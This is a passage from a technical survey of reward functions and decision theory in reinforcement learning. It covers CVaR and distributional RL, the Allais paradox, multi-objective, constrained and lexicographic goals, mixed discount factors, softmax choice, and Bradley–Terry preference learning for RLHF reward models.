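Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion can overestimate a policy's CVaR but never underestimate it. They also give an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

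### Distributional reinforcement learning

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return from each state, not only its mean. For a fixed policy, an exact recursion gives each state's distribution by mixing the distributions of the possible next states and adding the current reward. Any risk criterion can then be computed from that distribution. But the number of possible returns may grow exponentially with the number of steps, so practical algorithms store a summary, often a fixed number of quantiles.

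A state's return quantiles cannot be computed exactly from the quantiles of the states that follow it. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of two states, whose median returns are 4 and 6, and each of these gives its median with probability 0.6. The first state's median return is 4 if both otherwise return 0, but 6 if both otherwise return 10. The next states' medians are the same in both cases, so they do not determine the first state's median. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves this for any finite number of quantiles, and *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that storing additional statistics does not solve the problem. The maximum and minimum return can be computed exactly from those of the next states.

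Variance can be computed exactly for a fixed policy, because the means of Z and Z² together satisfy a recursion. Choosing actions by variance at each step still fails, as the example with payments of 0 and 1 shows.

Marthe and colleagues bound the error in the CVaR at level α of a task with H steps by H²D/(2αN), where N is the number of quantiles and D is the range of a single reward. With 1,000 quantiles, α = 0.1 and 70 steps with rewards of 0 or 1, the bound is 24.5, for a return between 0 and 70. In an experiment with these values, the error grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound does, but differed from the bound by a constant factor.

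Training with a risk criterion can be useful even if the designer cares only about the mean. Marthe and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that chose actions using a reweighted distribution learned faster or reached a higher expected return than agents trained in the usual way. They suggest that the criterion changes how the agent explores. A higher mean in these experiments is therefore not evidence that the agent optimized the risk criterion.

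### The Allais dispute

Whether these criteria are irrational depends on whether Independence is a requirement of rationality. The best-known case against it comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 asked people to make two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing;
- an 11 percent chance of $1 million, or a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

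Many people take the sure $1 million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second. This pattern violates Independence, because the two choices differ only in the outcome of an 89 percent chance that both options share, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982) allows both preferences, as does the similar risk-weighted utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as rational. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each further gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, then in the first choice the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.990. In the second, the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² ≈ 0.012 and the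 chance of $5 million is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. CVaR is a special case in which utility equals return and r(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

Buchak's defense is that a gamble has features that none of its outcomes has on its own, such as a guaranteed minimum. How much weight to give the worst case is then up to the person, just as the utilities are. Independence rules this out by requiring each part of a gamble to contribute separately to its value.

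Defenders of expected utility have several replies. Leonard Savage at first made Allais's choices himself, but reversed one after writing the options out as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Others say that ending with nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply ending with nothing. If the outcomes include this regret, the choices need not violate Independence. But if we may always redescribe outcomes this way, the axiom rules nothing out.

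The more serious objection is that agents who violate Independence may abandon their own plans, as the CVaR agent does in S. A defender can reply that a resolute agent would keep to its plan. But that agent would go long in S only because it might have received 11 instead of arriving there. An agent with the same criterion that started in S would go short, although both face the same future.

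## Several objectives, constraints and absolute priorities

A delivery robot may need to be fast, safe and cheap to run. Its designer can write a separate reward function for each aim, R₁, …, Rₖ, so that every policy has an expected return for each, J₁, …, Jₖ. Some rule must then turn these returns into one ranking of policies. The simplest, linear scalarization, gives each aim a weight and ranks policies by w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ. If all the aims share a discount factor, this sum is the expected return of a single Markov reward, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ.

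### Weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can express a rule for ranking policies by several rewards, R₁, …, Rₖ, only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking.

To see why, suppose that a single reward with expected return J expresses the rule. Two policies that do equally well on every aim must tie, so J must be the same for both. (Skalse and Abate's definition of a rule does not require such ties, but their proof relies on them.) J and all the Jᵢ are linear in the occupancy measure. If a linear function can change only when at least one of several other linear functions changes, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

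J = c + w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ

The constant c does not affect the ranking.

Harsanyi's theorem has the same form. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, as do the group's, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is (Pareto indifference). The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. Skalse and Abate's version replaces the people with the separate rewards and the group with the combined reward.

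Skalse and Abate could not apply Harsanyi's theorem directly because it assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. An MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries. Harsanyi's conclusion can fail under those conditions, but it holds for Markov rewards because finitely many state-action pairs determine every expected return.

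Neither theorem requires the weights to be positive. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* assumes only Pareto indifference, so that a group may give a sociopath's preferences negative weight. Positive weights require a stronger axiom, under which the group prefers an option if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

The max-min rule, which ranks policies by their worst result on any aim, is not a weighted sum. Of the two people in the fair-coin example, the first gets 1 if the agent takes the short route in the small MDP and the second gets 1 if it takes the long route, so their expected returns are 1 − q and q.

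| Probability of going long | First person | Second person | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Any weighted sum is a straight line in q, so if it ranks 0.3 and 0.7 equally, it must rank 0.5 equally with them. The max-min rule ranks 0.3 and 0.7 equally but 0.5 higher, so no weighted sum can reproduce it. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can express max-min only if one aim has the lowest expected return under every policy, in which case the other aims never matter. A weighted sum also can't reproduce a rule that counts how many aims reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 for each person, every q from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 2 and every other q scores 1, which no straight line can match.

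A max-min agent can randomize instead of remembering how much of each reward it has already received. The max-min rule depends only on expected returns, and for any policy with memory there is a memoryless random policy with the same occupancy measure. Skalse and Abate suggest, as an intuition, that the agent may need this memory, but that holds only if the designer forbids it to randomize.

A common objection to linear weights, made in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), is that some good compromises are not optimal for any weights. Suppose one action gives returns of 10 and 0 on two aims, another gives 0 and 10, and a compromise gives 4 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme actions scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. But an agent that tosses a fair coin between the extremes has an expected return of 5 on both aims, which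 is better than the compromise. The compromise is attractive only if the agent can't randomize or if the designer wants some return on both aims in every run. The latter goal is an expected utility over trajectories, so a reward with enough memory can express it.

### Constrained MDPs

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes the expected return of one reward function while keeping the expected return of each other reward function at or above a set minimum. Suppose the designer of the small MDP wants the highest expected return but allows the unlucky ending at most 20 percent of the time. The second reward function then gives −1 for the unlucky ending and 0 for everything else, and its expected return must be at least −0.2. Since the unlucky ending has probability q/2, the best policy goes long with probability q = 0.4 and has an expected return of 5.2.

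A standard way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier. With a penalty of λ for the unlucky ending, the expected return becomes

5 + q/2 − λq/2

Always going long is optimal if λ is below 1, and always going short is optimal if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy has a return of 5, so the right policy is optimal, but so is always going long, which violates the constraint.

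Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, whereas a constrained one may not, so no single penalty can make the two problems equivalent. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a reward that stays the same over time also cannot express a wider class of goals, those that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

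Szepesvári's own example also shows that the best policy can depend on where the agent might have started. The agent maximizes a main reward while keeping the expected return of a second reward from being negative. There are two states, L and R, and only the first step counts. In L, staying earns nothing, while moving to R earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. An agent that starts in R earns 1 under both.

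| Chance of starting in L | Best probability of moving right from L |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 1/3 |
| 100% | 0 |

An agent that finds itself in L therefore cannot choose correctly without knowing how likely it was to start in R.

Constrained problems are still easy to solve if the agent may randomize. The occupancy measures satisfy linear constraints, so linear programming finds the best one, and with n constraints the agent needs to randomize in at most n states. But Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to explain to customers, and that without them it is NP-hard even to tell whether any policy meets the constraints. The proof treats the states as N towns and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves its home town. If the agent always takes the same road out of each town, its return is exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it comes home every N steps, having visited every town once.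 Finding such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

Methods for ordinary rewards remain useful if the penalty keeps changing during learning, rising while the agent violates the constraint and falling otherwise. In the small MDP, if the penalty adjusts quickly and the policy slowly, q settles at 0.4. If the policy adjusts fully to each penalty, it jumps between always choosing short and always choosing long. Szepesvári found this oscillation in a simulation of a similar problem, and observed that most published algorithms of this type nevertheless adjusted the penalty more slowly than the policy. He concluded that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints, but that research on single rewards still deserves priority because its methods carry over.

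Bowling and colleagues answer that constrained goals can violate Independence and Continuity, which the hypothesis requires. The 20 percent limit violates both if any lottery within the limit is better than any lottery beyond it, and the expected return decides between lotteries within the limit.

To test Independence, we compare short for certain with the long gamble. The gamble exceeds the limit, so short is better. We then mix each with lucky, giving the original option a weight of 0.4 and lucky 0.6.

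| Lottery | Chance of unlucky | Within the limit? | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | Yes | 5 |
| Long gamble | 0.5 | No | 5.5 |
| 0.4 short, 0.6 lucky | 0 | Yes | 8.6 |
| 0.4 long gamble, 0.6 lucky | 0.2 | Yes | 8.8 |

Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with the gamble is now better. Independence does not allow this reversal.

For Continuity, look for a break-even probability between short and a gamble that gives lucky with probability p and unlucky otherwise. If p is below 0.8, the gamble exceeds the limit and is worse than short. If p is 0.8 or more, it is within the limit and has an expected return of at least 8.8, so it is better than short. There is no p at which the two are equally good. (Bowling and colleagues' printed example of this violation does not work, because it treats as infeasible a history that their Independence example needs to be feasible.)

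This answer shows what a designer gives up by adopting a constraint, but not that constrained goals are unreasonable. A limit on an average makes sense for a fleet of vehicles that share an emissions budget. If three quarters of the fleet start in L and one quarter in R, the vehicles in R make room in the budget for a third of those in L to move. The limit is harder to defend for a single vehicle that runs once, because what it may do in L depends on a start in R that never happened.

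### Absolute priorities

The robot owner from earlier, who rejects any gamble that might destroy the robot, violates only Continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfy the other three axioms (Completeness, Transitivity and Independence) if and only if they have a utility function whose values are vectors, compared entry by entry (as restated by Shakerinava and colleagues). The option with the higher first entry is better, and the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

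For the robot's owner, two entries are enough:

| Option | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 0 | 11 |
| Short | 0 | 5 |
| Unlucky | −1 | 0 |
| Long gamble | −0.5 | 5.5 |

Each entry for the long gamble is the average of the matching entries for lucky and unlucky. Short is better than the gamble because its first entry, 0, is greater than the gamble's, −0.5, so the second entries don't matter.

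These utilities are less unique than ordinary ones. The vector u can become Au + b, where b is any vector and A is a lower triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. With two entries, this means

u₁′ = a₁₁u₁ + b₁

u₂′ = a₂₁u₁ + a₂₂u₂ + b₂

where a₁₁ and a₂₂ are positive and a₂₁ can be any number. The first entry is unique up to scale and shift, like an ordinary utility. The second may also absorb any multiple of the first, because it only decides between options whose first entries are equal, and those options all gain the same amount. For example, with a₂₁ = 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, unlucky becomes (−1, −1,000) and no preference changes. The second entry of unlucky therefore means nothing by itself. The reverse is not allowed. If the first entry absorbed a multiple of the second, enough money could make up for a risk to the robot.

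The vectors can need infinitely many entries when fragments of every length are allowed, although Shakerinava and colleagues state that finitely many are always enough. Suppose someone compares two lotteries by the greatest length at which their probabilities differ, and prefers the lottery that makes this length more likely. Any difference at a longer length then outweighs all differences at shorter lengths, so representing these preferences takes infinitely many entries.

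Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries a given problem needs, so Shakerinava and colleagues propose an axiom that leads to exactly two. Under their "safety first" axiom, some outcome, such as the loss of the robot, is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If Continuity still holds among safe lotteries, people with these preferences first compare lotteries by their probability of safety and, if that is equal, by their expected utility given safety. Safe outcomes have utilities (0, u) and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0), as in the table.

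Adding memorylessness gives a recursion for fragments, by the same argument as for ordinary utilities, except that the uniqueness theorem now allows a matrix. For an event e followed by a fragment τ,

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards and Γ(e) is a lower triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, or the zero matrix if e ends the task. Under the safety-first axiom, a safe event that doesn't end the task has reward vector (0, r) for some number r, and the matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (r, γ). Multiplying this out gives

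u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))·r + γu₂(τ)

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so the reward r counts only if no disaster follows. Suppose an event with a reward of 4 precedes a continuation that ends in disaster with probability 0.1 and is otherwise worth 10. With γ = 1, the continuation has utility (−0.1, 9) and the whole fragment has utility (−0.1, 12.6). The second entry is the total reward of 14 multiplied by the 0.9 probability of safety.

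Earlier work on lexicographic rewards usually assumed a diagonal matrix, which adds up each entry of the reward separately. An agent with these rewards prefers a plan that collects a reward of 100 just before a disaster to one that doesn't, if both have the same risk of disaster. An agent that satisfies the safety-first axiom is indifferent between the two plans, because under that axiom all disasters are equally bad.

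Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that lexicographic goals, like ordinary rewards, have a policy without memory or randomness that is optimal from every starting state. The examples above showed that constrained goals lack this property. Lexicographic goals keep it because they still satisfy Independence. The theorem assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1, so it doesn't directly cover the safety-first model, whose matrix has a 1 in its top left corner. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, an agent can still find the best action by working backward from the end, though that action may depend on the time left.

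In the small MDP, the safety-first agent always goes short, while the agent with the 20 percent limit goes long 40 percent of the time. With a limit of zero, the two would choose the same actions, unless every available action is risky. In that case no policy can meet the limit, but the safety-first agent still chooses the smallest risk.

A large penalty can't fully reproduce an absolute priority. If the long route fails with probability 0.0001 and otherwise gives a reward of 11, a penalty of 60,000 for failure is just enough to make the agent go short. A smaller chance of failure would need a larger penalty, so no fixed penalty works in every environment. Even in a single environment, no penalty reproduces the owner's full ranking of policies. Suppose the agent can also stop for a certain reward of 0. The owner prefers always going short to always stopping, but prefers always stopping to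 any policy that goes short except for a tiny probability of going long. As that probability shrinks to zero, the expected return of the mixed policy approaches that of always going short. So a reward that ranks stopping above every such mixture can't also rank stopping below always going short.

Absolute priorities have a serious practical drawback because two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk. A delivery robot that puts safety first would wait an hour to reduce the chance of an accident by one in a billion, and if staying in the depot is safest, it would never deliver anything. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only aims that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon. Some algorithms avoid the problem by letting the agent give up a little of the first aim to gain on the second, but this tolerance is a kind of constraint.

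### Objectives with different discount factors

The results on weighted sums assumed one discount factor for all objectives. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives*, Pitis shows that they depend on this assumption. The paper's example is an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values each plan by adding its discounted returns from work and play.

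| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent will face the same choice with the same values, so it will put off work again. If it replans every day, it ends up always playing, which has the lowest value in the table.

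Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose two aims have weights w₁ and w₂, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, and consider two plans whose values differ by D₁ under the first aim and D₂ under the second. If an action comes first, these differences shrink to γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂. For the combined preferences to stay consistent over time, the combined difference must also shrink by a single factor γ:

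w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

This must hold for all pairs of plans. A pair with D₂ = 0 gives γ = γ₁, and a pair with D₁ = 0 gives γ = γ₂, so the two discount factors must be equal. If they differ, no Markov reward can combine the aims consistently over time and still satisfy Pareto indifference.

The solution is to multiply each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor after each step. In the example, play has a weight of 0.5 after one step and work has 0.9. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. Play's weight shrinks faster than work's, so working remains the better choice from then on. The combined reward depends on the past, but the agent needs to remember only one extra number per aim, or just the number of steps taken if the discount factors are constant.

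This consistency lets the initial weights determine all later behavior, which is hard to justify for an agent that serves several generations. Pitis proposes to let old weights fade by mixing them with the current ones at every step. In one calculation, the agent's tastes shift over ten steps toward occasional play. An agent that keeps the original plan forever gets a value of 3.200, as judged at the start. If the old weights keep 98 percent of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step, for a value of 3.198. If the old weights keep no influence, the value falls to 2.635.

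### Incomplete preferences and the "reward is enough" dispute

Someone who cannot decide how much one aim is worth relative to another has incomplete preferences. Aumann (1962) developed a theory of utility for such people in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. His 1964 correction, which has the same title, added conditions to a theorem that was false as first stated. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

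Suppose a person's set contains two functions for the small MDP. Both give 11 to lucky and 0 to unlucky, but one gives 5 to short and the other gives it 6.6. A gamble between lucky and unlucky is better than short if the chance of lucky is above 0.6, and worse if it is below 5/11. Between those values, the two functions rank the gamble and short differently, so the person has no preference. There is now a range of probabilities instead of a single break-even point, and the long gamble falls within it because its odds are even.

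One argument for forcing a trade-off is that the agent in S still has to act. Another is that, without a fixed trade-off, it may make a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Suppose the person holds short with a bonus of 0.1, swaps it for the long gamble, and then swaps the gamble for short without the bonus. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the person has lost 0.1 under both utility functions. Any fixed average of the two functions would prevent this loss while respecting every comparison on which they agree. The person could also prevent it by never accepting something worse than an option they gave up earlier, but they would have to remember those options.

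The argument against forcing a trade-off is that the weights would be more precise than the designer's beliefs. It is part of a larger dispute about whether a single reward is enough. In *Reward is enough*, which proposed the hypothesis described earlier, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) wrote that a single number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied that the single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry.

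The theorems in this section support Vamplew and colleagues on what rewards can express. A Markov reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but not constraints or absolute priorities, and it needs memory to combine objectives with different discount rates. This does not refute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about how abilities arise. In their example, an agent that gets 1 for each round pebble it collects might need to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. It could develop all of these abilities while pursuing a goal that nobody should want. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. Lecture slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better slogan, which leaves open how to write the goals.

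Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the value of food relative to water changes with the animal's condition. But a single Markov reward can allow for this if the state records how hungry and thirsty the animal is. Their safety argument, which compares the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources, has a similar weakness. Both agents are dangerous because their rewards leave out nearly everything people care about. Using a vector of rewards doesn't ensure that safety is included, and a weighted sum could include it.

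Vamplew and colleagues' best argument is that an agent that learns about each aim separately can adapt almost at once when people change their minds about the weights. It can also explain which trade-off led to a bad decision. An agent that receives only the weighted total may have to learn again from scratch, because it can't tell which aim produced the total. They propose a cycle in which the agent computes good policies for many possible trade-offs and follows the one that best fits its current trade-off. An overseer, either a person or an AI, then reviews the results and may change the trade-off. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory and the system has never had to weigh animal safety against production, it can recognize that it lacks a trade-off and ask a person or shut down. The agent can still use weighted sums, keeping its aims separate while it learns and acting on a single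 set of weights at any given time.

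## When random choice makes the scale of reward matter

Multiplying every reward by 10 gives an agent that maximizes expected return no reason to change its behavior. But it does change the behavior of an agent that chooses at random, with higher probabilities for better actions. Researchers often model people as choosing this way, and many learning algorithms train agents to do so.

### Softmax choice

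The usual formula is the softmax, or Boltzmann, policy:

π(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over the actions a′ in s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking a and acting optimally afterward. The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent ignores the rewards and picks uniformly, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. In the small MDP, "short" is worth 5 and "long" 5.5.

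| Rewards | β | Probability of "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.62 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Original | 10 | 0.99 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Shaped with Φ(S) = −2, Φ(M) = 3 | 1 | 0.62 |

Choices therefore reveal only the product of β and the reward scale. As Pitis notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, a claim about the right temperature is meaningless until the reward scale is fixed.

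If β is known, the choice probabilities fix the scale of the reward. The log-odds of "long" are ln(0.622/0.378) ≈ 0.5, which is β times the difference between the two action values. Skalse and colleagues prove that a softmax policy with a known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution among the next states. The order of policies determines it only up to those two changes and positive scaling, so an agent that makes softmax mistakes with a known β reveals more about the reward than a complete ranking of policies does.

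An observer who assumes the wrong β learns rewards that are too large or too small by a constant factor, but still ranks policies correctly. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this is the only mistake about the softmax model that is guaranteed to leave that ranking correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that even slight errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a reward function far from the true one.

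### What noisy comparisons reveal

Instead of watching someone act, a program can learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two trajectories or fragments and picks the better one. The standard model, known as Bradley–Terry, applies softmax to the two returns:

Pr(ζ₁ chosen over ζ₂) = e^(βG(ζ₁)) / (e^(βG(ζ₁)) + e^(βG(ζ₂)))

The log odds of the choice are then β times the difference in return. With β = 0.1, a person picks lucky over short 64.6 percent of the time and short over unlucky 62.2 percent of the time. The log odds are 0.6 and 0.5, and their ratio of 6/5 gives a break-even probability of 5/11. These comparisons contain the same information as preferences between lotteries, even though the person has never considered a gamble.

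A person who never made mistakes would reveal only the ranking of the trajectories, which is the same for utilities of 11, 5 and 0 as for 6, 5 and 0. The frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are in utility.

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what such data determine about the reward if β is known and the data are unlimited. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine everything that preferences over lotteries do, and also the scale of the reward. Comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. A person with β = 0.1 prefers "short" to the empty fragment 62.2 percent of the time, so the reward for "short" must be 5.

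Both results depend on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a person's preferences over lotteries give three trajectories utilities of 11, 5 and 0, but how often they pick the worse of two trajectories depends on the difference between the square roots of these numbers. Even with unlimited data, a program that assumes Bradley–Terry noise would infer utilities proportional to 3.32, 2.24 and 0. It would then have the agent choose the short option, although the person prefers the long gamble.

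A careful person is also hard to learn from, because they rarely make mistakes. At β = 1, they would make about 2.5 mistakes per 1,000 comparisons of lucky with short, and 6.7 per 1,000 comparisons of short with unlucky, so measuring the difference in log odds accurately would take thousands of comparisons.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that learning β requires comparisons whose true reward differences are already known. The survey also describes a different noise model, in which the person follows the Bradley–Terry formula 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random.

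### Noise that varies between comparisons

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers people who examine some comparisons more closely than others. A choice can be close to 50–50 because the options are about equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice, as with a fluent answer that contains a subtle error. Under Bradley–Terry, both look like a small difference in reward. If β is the same for every comparison, this only changes the scale of the learned reward, but if β varies, the learned ranking can also be wrong.

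For example, suppose β for the small MDP's three trajectories is 0.1 when comparing short with unlucky, but only 0.01 for the two comparisons that involve lucky.

| Comparison | Difference in return | β | Better option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky against short | 6 | 0.01 | 51.5% |
| Lucky against unlucky | 11 | 0.01 | 52.7% |
| Short against unlucky | 5 | 0.1 | 62.2% |

The majority is right for every pair. But when each pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total share of wins. Short wins 55.4 percent of its comparisons on average and lucky wins 52.1 percent, so the fit gives short the higher reward. Xing constructs a similar reversal and proves that, without further assumptions, many different combinations of reward and attention produce the same choices, so the fitting method is not the only cause.

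If a single reward explains the choices, the log odds of lucky over short and of short over unlucky must add up to the log odds of lucky over unlucky. Here they add up to 0.06 + 0.5 = 0.56 instead of 0.11, so no single reward explains the choices. Xing found inconsistencies of this kind, larger than sampling error could explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. No scalar reward fits those votes exactly, though the test by itself doesn't show that varying attention is the cause.

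### The entropy bonus and Independence

Softmax, used so far to describe imperfect choosers, is also the best policy for an agent that gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is 1/β times the policy's entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it picks uniformly. In S with β = 1, the best policy goes long with probability 0.62. Its expected return is 5.31 and its entropy is 0.66, for a total of 5.97.

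This total is higher than the value of either action. That violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two lotteries can never be better than the better of the two. If both routes have the same expected return, the bonus can even make a fair coin toss the single best policy, which no reward alone can do.

The bonus also explains why scale matters. With two actions, the entropy is at most ln 2, about 0.69, however large the rewards are. Multiplying the rewards by 10 widens the gap between the routes from 0.5 to 5, so the agent takes the better route almost every time.

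Under softmax without the bonus, an additional option can make the agent worse off. If "stop" is also available in S, with a reward of 0, a softmax agent with β = 1 stops about once in 400 times, and its expected return falls from 5.31 to 5.30. With the bonus included, the total rises slightly.

Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. When the environment determines what happens, the outcome is imposed on the agent, and Independence is appropriate. When the agent itself picks, it could still have done otherwise, and that freedom may be worth something. Pitis's axioms treat the two cases differently:

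- **Expected utility for chance.** The vNM axioms hold for lotteries over deterministic plans, in which all randomness comes from outside the agent.
- **Dynamic consistency.** This is the axiom from Pitis's earlier work, and it again produces a reward and a multiplier for each action.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. Also, an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
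- **Monotonicity.** A better action gets a higher probability, and improving an action never lowers the value of the choice.

Assuming also that the first two axioms' recursion still holds when later choices are random, Pitis proves that an agent with at least three actions and multipliers below 1 satisfies these axioms if and only if, for some β above 0, it follows the softmax policy and values each state at

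V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ e^(βQ(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a)E[V(s′)]

This pair of formulas is the soft Bellman equation. Here Q includes the bonuses from later choices, unlike the Q in the earlier softmax formula. V(s) equals the expected value of the agent's action plus the entropy bonus.

The softmax form comes from comparing three actions. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of the probabilities of two actions whose values differ by d. If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, multiplying the two ratios must give the ratio for a and c:

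ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = e^(βd). A second argument gives the bonus. The total value of a set of actions must not depend on the order in which one adds them, so removing an action with probability p must lower the value by −(1/β) ln(1 − p). In S with β = 1, "short" has probability 0.378, so removing it should lower the value by −ln 0.622 = 0.47. The value does fall from 5.97 to 5.5.

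With only two actions, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the first part of IIA, so the theorem does not justify the Bradley–Terry formula for choices between two options. Pitis also acknowledges that the theorem depends heavily on the second part of IIA, which is a strong assumption, and that the axioms take the value of choosing for granted.

That value can be hard to defend. Suppose an agent with β = 1 chooses between two rooms and then presses one button in the room it chose. One room has ten identical buttons, each worth 5, and the other has a single button worth 5.5. The soft value of the first room is 5 + ln 10 ≈ 7.3, so the agent enters it 86 percent of the time, although the extra buttons add nothing. If all rewards are ten times as large, the rooms are worth 52.3 and 55, and the agent's preference reverses.

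The scale of reward can even determine whether a finite value exists. Pitis gives an example with one state and two actions, a safe one with a reward of 10 and a multiplier of 0.5, and a risky one with a reward of −25 and a multiplier of 2. The best deterministic plan is to always take the safe action, which is worth 20. But a softmax agent sometimes takes the risky action, and if β is below 0.38, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. With β = 1 it has one, but dividing both rewards by 10 removes it. Given a technical condition, horizon continuity, the axiom from Pitis's earlier work that makes the far future eventually negligible, rules out such cases.

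### Near-duplicate options

IIA treats every action as a separate alternative, even when several are practically the same. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 percent and the other response 9 percent. Economists address this with the nested logit model, which first chooses between groups of similar options and then within a group. If β is 10 within the group of paraphrases and 1 between groups, the paraphrases' combined probability falls to about 56 percent.

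Assuming IIA also causes problems when a program learns from people's preferences. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows that human preferences between texts violate IIA, and that algorithms based on this assumption can reward responses that people do not prefer. The problem is worst for newer kinds of questions, such as those that ask people to choose among more than two responses.

### Reward models for language models

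In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x. Developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model r(x, y) to these choices, usually with β set to 1, and then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

The comparisons depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding any number b(x) to all rewards for prompt x therefore doesn't change them. Each prompt is a starting state, so this is potential shaping with a different potential for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding b(x) doesn't change the best policy in RLHF either.

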